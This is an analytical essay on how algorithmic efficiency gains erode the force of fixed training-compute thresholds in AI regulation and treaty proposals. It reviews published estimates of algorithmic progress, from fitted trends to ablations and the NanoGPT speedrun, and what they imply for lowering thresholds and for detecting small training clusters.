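# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the scheduled lowering of AI compute thresholds

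## Why a fixed compute threshold loses force as algorithms improve

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an AI developer or to the owner of a computing site. The European Union uses one to decide which general-purpose models need extra safety work, and several proposals for international agreements would use others to ban the largest training runs. Researchers keep finding better methods and better data, so the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability falls every year. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops distinguishing the most capable models from the rest. Some drafters would lower the threshold over time to account for this. Whether that works depends on how fast the required computation falls and on how small a computing site inspectors can find.

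### What the rules count, and why

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, while a computer runs large amounts of data through it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand of these chips perform a thousand times as many.

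The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement built on compute thresholds. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI concedes that it would rather limit what models can do. But nobody knows a model's abilities until training has finished, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. By contrast, developers calculate a training run's compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs need physical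 sites that draw a lot of power, and that governments can deny access to advanced chips through export controls.

Training compute also roughly tracks a model's ability. Experiments have established scaling laws that relate the compute used in training to a model's loss, its error on a prediction task. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on useful tasks, and better performance tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They want thresholds to serve only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself determining what happens next. A treaty that bans training runs above a threshold depends much more on that number, because a dangerous model trained below it may never be tested.

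Developers cannot evade a fixed compute threshold simply by using less computation, because that produces a weaker model. This is true only while the training method stays the same.

### Three kinds of threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP in total, which it calls the Strict Threshold. It would also require developers to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and get approval for them. Existing law mostly resembles the second rule in a milder form. Developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, and a United States executive order required reports above 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked in January 2025.

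The third kind of threshold caps the speed of a chip cluster that may operate without monitoring, whereas the other two concern total compute. The draft sets the cap at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The revoked American order also had a rule of this type, for clusters with fast networking and a speed above 10^20 operations per second.

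A total and a speed convert into each other by division. For the Strict Threshold and the largest unmonitored cluster:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks it might attract notice. The cap on clusters supports the ban on runs, because anyone whose cluster is small enough to avoid monitoring would need two years to break the ban. Assuming every chip runs at its full rated speed, the same division gives the run times for other compute totals and cluster sizes.

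| Total | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 3 years | 12 days |

Real clusters run below their rated speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in their cost estimates, which would double every entry. Even so, the top left cell shows a gap in the draft, because within a week or two a cluster that needs no monitoring can pass the level at which runs need approval.

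### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the computation needed for a given capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls this "software progress" because most of the gain may come from better training data. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The essay cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's ability for about 3% of its training compute.

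Falling training costs only partly reflect better algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that drop came from cheaper and faster chips, which let more people afford a run of a given size. The rest came from better algorithms, and only these change what a run of that size can produce.

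The model used by Pilz and colleagues can be written as p = f(b), where b is the computation spent, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f represents current methods. Better methods raise f at every value of b, so each year a given p requires a smaller b (the access effect) and a given b yields a larger p (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues define both effects in terms of money, but the same reasoning works in FLOP. If the threshold stays at a fixed b, the best model anyone may lawfully train below it improves every year. To keep the permitted performance constant, the threshold has to fall as fast as the access effect reduces the computation needed to reach that performance.

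Researchers account for efficiency gains with effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10^24 FLOP today has the effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP run in 2024. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against setting thresholds in effective compute, although such thresholds would seem to adjust for efficiency gains without a schedule. The efficiency gain depends on the measure of performance, and experts have not agreed on one. It becomes known only after training, and checking it may require a company's technical secrets. Epoch AI stresses that some innovations help large runs much more than small ones, so a single multiplier may be wrong for runs of a different size. A drafter who wants to keep the permitted ability level constant is left with a raw FLOP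 threshold that somebody has to revise.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his remarks, including a warning that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it backed California's AI law, SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish attributed a large share of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, not only to more computation. He was describing most models, not all, so the very strongest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold meant for frontier models still missed some of them.

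### Catch-up and frontier progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the speed of algorithmic progress. One is the catch-up rate, the factor by which the least compute needed to match a capability falls each year after someone first reaches it. This rate is fairly simple to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

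Frontier algorithmic progress is the contribution of better algorithms to the most advanced models at a given level of computation. Measuring it involves estimating how much computation a team with old methods would have needed to match a new model. Nobody tests this at full size, so researchers train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

The two rates can differ. Catch-up may be faster because developers can distil the leading model or use it to generate training data, and because after a first success, others know the capability is achievable. At the frontier, extra computation may bring diminishing returns, which would make each algorithmic gain more valuable. Published estimates of how much the computation needed for a given capability falls each year range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, which is wide enough to change conclusions about treaties.

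The catch-up rate matters most for a verification system, which is meant to detect even the smallest training run that could produce a forbidden capability (its detection target). A violator can copy published methods and train on the outputs of existing models to match a capability others have already achieved, so the minimum compute it needs falls at the catch-up rate. Frontier progress has more bearing on when a dangerous capability first appears.

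If an agreement works, nobody reaches the dangerous level, so there is no model at that level for others to catch up with. A commenter on Scher's post argued similarly that if cheap models are cheap because developers distilled them from expensive ones, the implications for governance are less dire, since someone must train the expensive one first. That seems right for distillation, and it is a reason to think catch-up would slow under a ban. The argument is weaker if the leading models are already close to the danger level when the agreement begins. MIRI thinks this plausible, and its draft lets people keep using those models. Better algorithms and cleaner data would also help developers reach a capability nobody had yet reached. The catch-up rate is therefore a cautious planning figure, probably somewhat high for capabilities beyond those of any existing model.

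### Two consequences for an agreement

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that a treaty's training compute threshold works only under two conditions: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model that developers can train below the threshold must be harmless enough to permit. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions.

Once a declared, lawful run below the threshold can yield a catastrophically dangerous model, the threshold has to come down. Barnett includes in that category models that could substantially help in building a more dangerous successor. Lowering the threshold forbids or burdens more harmless work and brings smaller developers under the rules. Heim and Koessler also argue that a threshold need fall no faster than algorithms improve, and perhaps more slowly, because society may get better at defending itself against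 models of a given ability. This is a fair point about ordinary regulation, but it applies less well to the models Barnett has in mind, where one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, and no one knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

The other consequence, which is harder to fix, is that dangerous runs begin to fit on small, unmonitored clusters as the required computation shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP today and that the figure falls tenfold a year. After two years it would need 10^23 FLOP, which the largest cluster left unmonitored by the MIRI draft could perform in about 73 days at full speed. After three years the same cluster would need about a week. Lowering the Strict Threshold to match would make those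 runs illegal but no easier to detect. Governments could also shrink the permitted cluster, but they would then have to track many more sites and owners. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip sufficed, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

Better algorithms push drafters to lower the threshold, but a higher one is easier to monitor. MIRI observes that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run, and admits that a cluster of 16 H100s probably escapes reliable monitoring already. Every monitoring system has a detection limit, the smallest undeclared site it can find with reasonable reliability. Lowering the threshold helps only while runs that violate it still need sites above that limit. Barnett expects that restraint lasting more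 than a few months would also need some restrictions on research into more efficient AI methods. It is unclear how long a falling threshold can stay within reach of inspectors and intelligence agencies, and whether an agreement could slow the fall enough to matter.

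## Trends fitted to published training results

Lowering a compute threshold on a schedule requires an estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. The oldest way to get one is from published training results. Researchers pick a score on a standard test, collect models that reached it in different years, and compare how much compute each took to train. Later studies fit one statistical model to hundreds of results at once. The three main studies of this kind use results from 2012 to 2023, so they predate most of the methods behind current models. They matter now mainly because one of them is the source of the rate that policy papers usually cite, a threefold fall in required compute each year.

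### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that started the modern wave of interest in the field in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses include the correct label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of the later networks, mostly with the recommended settings, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Moore's law,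 the historical trend in chip efficiency, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same years.

Small choices change this result considerably. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its training data but was within half a point of its final accuracy after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, a 2017 system matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months.

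Hernandez and Brown suspected that their 44-fold figure understated total algorithmic progress, because it counts only the savings made after a system first reached the score. It leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with enlarging earlier systems. In the previous section's terms, the figure is a catch-up rate and excludes frontier progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out a different problem. The measured rate of progress depends on the score chosen. An easy score makes progress look slow, because old methods can reach it with modest extra compute. A hard score makes progress look extremely fast, because old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. They therefore fitted a model to 124 published ImageNet results, starting with AlexNet, rather than fixing a score. In the model, accuracy depends on compute,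 the number of training images and the calendar year. By comparing the effect of a year with the effect of extra compute, they estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

They also used the model to show how much the halving time could depend on the chosen score. The model implies a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on the first guess, and less than one month for 88%, which was close to the best results of the time. These are predictions from a fitted curve, however, and Hernandez and Brown had found nearly the same halving time for AlexNet's accuracy (16 months) as for that of a stronger network, ResNet-50 (17 months). The possible dependence on the score still matters for treaties, because the capability that an agreement is meant to prevent lies at or beyond the best existing models, where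 this method is least reliable.

### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They gathered over 400 language models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and kept the 231 that had all the information they needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The tests were WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. On both, the loss L falls as a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next.

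Their starting point was a scaling law from 2022, widely known as Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. Ho and colleagues then let both terms shrink with time as well:

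L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure how fast methods improve. A model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text now gets a lower loss each year, as if N and D had grown. N behaves as if it grew at a rate of a/α a year, and D at a rate of b/β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the time in which the required compute halves is:

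halving time = ln 2 ÷ (a/α + b/β)

The fitted values were a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The ratios a/α and b/β sum to about 0.96 a year, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. This differs from the reported median of 8.4 months because of rounding and the way repeated fits were summarised. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, usually rounded to 5 to 14.

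To turn a halving time into a yearly factor, divide 12 months by the halving time and raise 2 to that power. For 8 months:

2^(12/8) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

The "threefold a year" cited in the policy literature is this figure rounded up. The ends of the interval, halving times of 5 and 14 months, correspond to efficiency gains of 5.3 and 1.8 times a year.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much compute is saved by the transformer, a 2017 network design that nearly all current language models use. They added a term to their equation that lowers the loss by a fixed percentage if a model is a transformer, and they estimated that reduction at 4.6%. Because loss falls very slowly as compute rises, a developer without the transformer would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to do equally well (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). That is close to two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate.

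As a check, they looked for models that matched well-known earlier ones with less compute, much as Hernandez and Brown had done. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The GPT-2 and Gopher figures fall within the interval of the main estimate and the Megatron-LM figure lies just outside it, so the result again depends on the choice of reference model.

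These figures come from the March 2024 preprint. In the version presented at NeurIPS that year, Ho and colleagues kept the headline estimate of about 8 months but widened the interval to 2–22 months, now at the 90% level. Their preferred version of the model gave 6.1 months, or nearly fourfold a year, and their estimate for the transformer rose to 9.6 times. The wider interval has had far less influence than the original.

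| Study | Task | Halving time in months | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, from 2012 | 9 (4–25) | 2.5 (1.4–8) |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Text, 2012–2023 | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS | Text, 2012–2023 | about 8 (2–22) | 2.8 (1.5–64) |

The yearly factors follow from the halving times by the conversion above.

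### What the language-model trend leaves out

The study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its estimate omits progress from post-training, in which developers teach the pre-trained model to reason through problems, follow instructions and use tools. Developers now put a large share of their effort into this stage. The estimate is also based on prediction error, which is not what a treaty is meant to limit. A model that predicts Wikipedia slightly better may or may not be better at designing a pathogen or writing an exploit, and the equation has no term for either ability.

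The data are also noisy. Papers often omit the number of parameters, few results date from before 2017, and research groups processed the test texts in different ways. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from better use of parameters or better use of data, because a and b were each statistically indistinguishable from zero and only their combined effect was clear. They also could not separate better algorithms from better training text. That distinction hardly matters for setting a threshold, since either one lowers the compute a violator needs, but it matters for an agreement that tries to slow progress by restricting research.

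Most of the models were small, and about 80% of those with a known compute figure took between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft sets its Monitored Threshold at 10^22 FLOP, so the trend comes mostly from runs that the draft would not regulate. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, and Ho and colleagues were cautious about extending their trend. Taken literally, it implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction. They did not think they had shown that developers could train very small models to match much larger ones.

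The most serious problem is that later models were usually both larger and better designed, since physical training compute was doubling about every six months over the same years. The equation attributes improvement partly to size and partly to date, but the data do little to separate the two effects because size and date rose together. The equation also assumes that all laboratories in a given year were equally skilled.

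*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how this last assumption can bias the estimates. Laboratories decide how large a run to attempt after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. If laboratories with better methods use more data, the fit attributes to data some of the gains that came from methods, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the fit overestimates it. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

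He also had reason to suspect an overestimate. Ho and colleagues found β to be about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the size of the run. Since the rate of progress is b/β, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. With the larger β, the exponential rate for the data term, which accounts for nearly all of the estimated gain, would drop from 0.9 to about 0.1 a year. The compute needed would then fall by roughly a tenth each year instead of by a factor of three, and a threshold could stay where it was for a long time.

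Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had already offered another explanation for the low β. Most of their models lie in a range of sizes where steep and shallow scaling laws give similar slopes, so the two could not be distinguished from the data. I don't expect the true rate to be anywhere near as low as a tenth a year, since direct comparisons between models, including the checks against GPT-2 and Gopher, show much faster falls. But Whitfill's objection applies to nearly any estimate drawn from published results. As a remedy, he suggests experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves.

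### How "threefold a year" became the standard figure

Before 2024, the main result available to policy writers was Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, which Pilz and colleagues cited in 2023 as a 97.7% reduction in compute. After Ho and colleagues published a figure for language models, the kind of AI that most worried policymakers, that figure became the main one cited. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher calls their study "the canonical paper" on the subject.

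The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment for governments by a large group of experts, converts the eight-month halving time to a threefold yearly improvement. It then projects a total gain of about 27-fold by the end of 2026, which is three years at a factor of three, without giving a range for the uncertainty in the halving time. Without the rounding, a halving every eight months gives 23-fold over three years, and the 5-to-14-month interval gives anything from 6-fold to about 150-fold.

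Other papers dropped the interval too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the threefold fall as the current rate for a given level of capability, although the underlying data ended in 2023 and measured text prediction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies the threefold figure by the growth in physical training compute, about 4.5-fold a year, to get growth in effective compute of more than tenfold a year. It then applies a further factor of three a year for post-training, which comes from a separate, informal estimate for which Anthropic gave no reasoning.

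More recent papers tend to give ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year, and Barnett cites a range of three- to 60-fold.

### The lead author's view in 2026

Anson Ho, the first author of the language-model study, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in the Epoch AI essay on software progress. He calls it "pretty shoddy" and sees no sense in confidently stating a rate of threefold or any other specific number. He concedes that his paper's assumption of equal quality across laboratories is clearly false, and describes Whitfill's criticism as potentially devastating. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, though fixing it changed little. The essay still lists the study's central estimate as threefold, with an interval from 1.5 to 64.

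Ho nonetheless thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year. Different estimation methods all allow for rates that high, and individual comparisons support them. One of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b, scores far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though it used about the same amount of training compute. Comparing OpenAI's models on that test suggests a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency each year.

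His best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. He says this might change from day to day. His guess is higher than his 2024 estimate partly because it covers more of the training process and partly because studies of models released since 2023 have found faster rates.

Ho is also uneasy about the tenfold figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. He suspects that better training data explain much of the gap, and that a few innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run explain much of the rest.

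The difference between the two estimates compounds quickly. A treaty schedule based on threefold annual gains would lower a threshold 27-fold in three years. At Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 1,000-fold over the same period, so a run at the lowered threshold would have 37 times the compute needed to match what the original threshold permitted. At the low end of his range, the compute needed would fall only eightfold, and the threshold would be more than three times lower than necessary.

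## Controlled experiments on individual algorithms

To correct for the bias in published results, Whitfill proposed that researchers choose the algorithm and the amount of compute themselves. Several have now done so at small scale. They estimate that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, well short of threefold. Much of the threefold figure may come from a few changes that help large training runs far more than small ones.

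### Removing one improvement at a time

The usual method is ablation. Researchers take a modern model, put back the older version of one component, retrain it, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If the modern model needs 10^15 FLOP and the altered one needs 1.5 × 10^15, the newer component reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5. Each altered model needs its own tuning, especially of the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, because otherwise the older component looks worse than it is.

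Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablation to look for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' fitted trend. Their base model was a 3.6-million-parameter transformer trained on web text. They compared all versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Only a very weak model would have a loss that high.

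| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Applied before each block instead of after | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | Plain gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which lets layers represent curved relationships | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
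| Learning-rate schedule | Several common versions | under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains overstate the total improvement when multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. They found the same pattern when comparing the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, rather than the predicted 21.7 times less.

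The researchers took estimates from other studies for improvements they could not test well. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, might improve efficiency by a factor of 2, better training data by a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into units by a factor of 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total of about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

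### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some improvements are worth more in larger runs. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. For each design they fitted a curve to the best loss L achieved with compute C:

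L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on this text. A was 86.2 and α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening.

To see by how much, take an LSTM trained with C FLOP and find the compute C′ at which a transformer reaches the same loss:

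86.2 × C′^(−0.093) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Solving for the ratio gives:

C ÷ C′ ≈ C^0.2796 ÷ 4,175

At C = 10^20 the ratio is 390,000 ÷ 4,175, or about 93. At C = 10^25 it is 9.76 million ÷ 4,175, or about 2,300, which is 25 times as large. A regulator that set a threshold of 10^20 FLOP in the LSTM era would have had to cut it about 93-fold after the transformer arrived to keep the permitted loss the same. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have needed a cut of about 2,300-fold.

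The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. A rule published by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020 put most of any extra compute into model size. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that model and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that the correction saves, by assuming that the Chinchilla law is true and that developers had followed the earlier rule. Their fitted curves and this formula give the following gains at different sizes:

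| Compute used with the older method (FLOP) | LSTM to transformer | Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 93 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1,200 | 18 |
| 10^25 | 2,300 | 46 |

The two columns should not be multiplied together, because the transformers in the experiment already used the better balance.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 to everything else, for a total of about 3,360. The 3.7 comes from the same formula as the table's second column. The 352 is for transformers sized by the older Kaplan rule, so it is not directly comparable with the first column. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic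 terms. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold a year for a 22,000-fold gain.

The total is sensitive to the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, gave an earlier estimate of 6,930, about twice the current one. They concede that few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, accepts that scale-dependence probably explains part of the measured progress, but he calls the extrapolation heroic. He also points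 out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependence.

The direct measurements are more reliable, because the transformer's lead grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range that the team tested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues counted as a constant factor of 2, also seems to grow with scale. It cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but the gain grows with compute in both studies.

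Scale-dependence also makes the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline. If developers trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more and more compute, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of 2. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would stop the growth in the gain over the LSTM, because a transformer's lead over an LSTM does not change at a fixed run size.

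### Separating data from methods

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one model recipe and one collection of text, both openly published. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from web pages popular on Reddit to a heavily filtered scrape of the web. They trained models on combinations of the two, using five amounts of compute from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

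At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Changing both together raised it about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain, here giving 44-fold.

Patel and Han doubt that large models would gain as much from better data as small ones do. A small model has little capacity, so a developer has to choose its text carefully, while a large one can still improve by training on a lot of mediocre text. They also suspect that many new methods were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot show.

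### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest provides more evidence. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a fixed loss of 3.28 on a set of web pages. By March 2026, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup. Every record comes with its code, so outsiders can see what changed.

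The 31-fold gain took under two years, but the starting program reproduced a model from 2019, and many of the early records applied methods that other researchers had published since then. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), therefore spread the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.61-fold a year. He also had AI models estimate the FLOP used by each record holder. By these estimates, nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations, and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold over the life of the contest, so the result is directly relevant to a threshold counted in FLOP.

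The contest fixes the training data, so it leaves out gains from better data, an important source of progress. Gundlach guesses that better data, and better use of it, would add another factor of 10 and raise the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. He infers this from incomplete information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2 and from scores on a single test of commonsense completion.

| Estimate | What varied | Period | Yearly factor |
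|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^18 FLOP | Methods, from LSTMs onward | 2012–2023 | 1.58 |
| Gundlach, speedrun | Methods, with data fixed | 2019–2026 | 1.61 |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | Methods and data | 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted trend | Methods and data together | 2012–2023 | about 2.8 |

The first three rows agree more closely than they should, since only one includes the arrival of the transformer and only one includes data. Gundlach calls the match between the first two suspiciously close. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the ablation results predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun implies 6.77-fold. The three figures make a rate near threefold unlikely for small pre-training runs, but they do not establish that the true rate is 1.6.

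The speedrun is imperfect evidence because contestants have spent two years tuning one small model to one target, and some of their tricks may work only there. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said he does not expect some of them to work in larger models. Gundlach, however, found similar but slightly smaller gains when the methods were applied to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) set a record in October 2026, cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or word fragments. That sixfold gain is larger than the contest's other gains since 2025 combined. Such hints may do much less for a large model, which can learn common sequences without them. If they carry over to other small models, however, the rate of 1.6 is already out of date.

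### Byrnes's decomposition of "algorithmic progress"

People who quote a yearly rate often mean different things by it. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to sort them out. He writes that he has never trained a language model, and he asked for corrections. He divides progress into five parts:

- Improvements to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer, he thinks these were worth perhaps a factor of 10 between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year.
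- Methods that let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but could not quantify.
- Optimisations for particular chips and clusters. These have a ceiling, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its rated speed, and they save time and money without reducing FLOP.
- Better training data, including data that stronger models generate.
- New kinds of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length, which he does not think can be expressed as efficiency.

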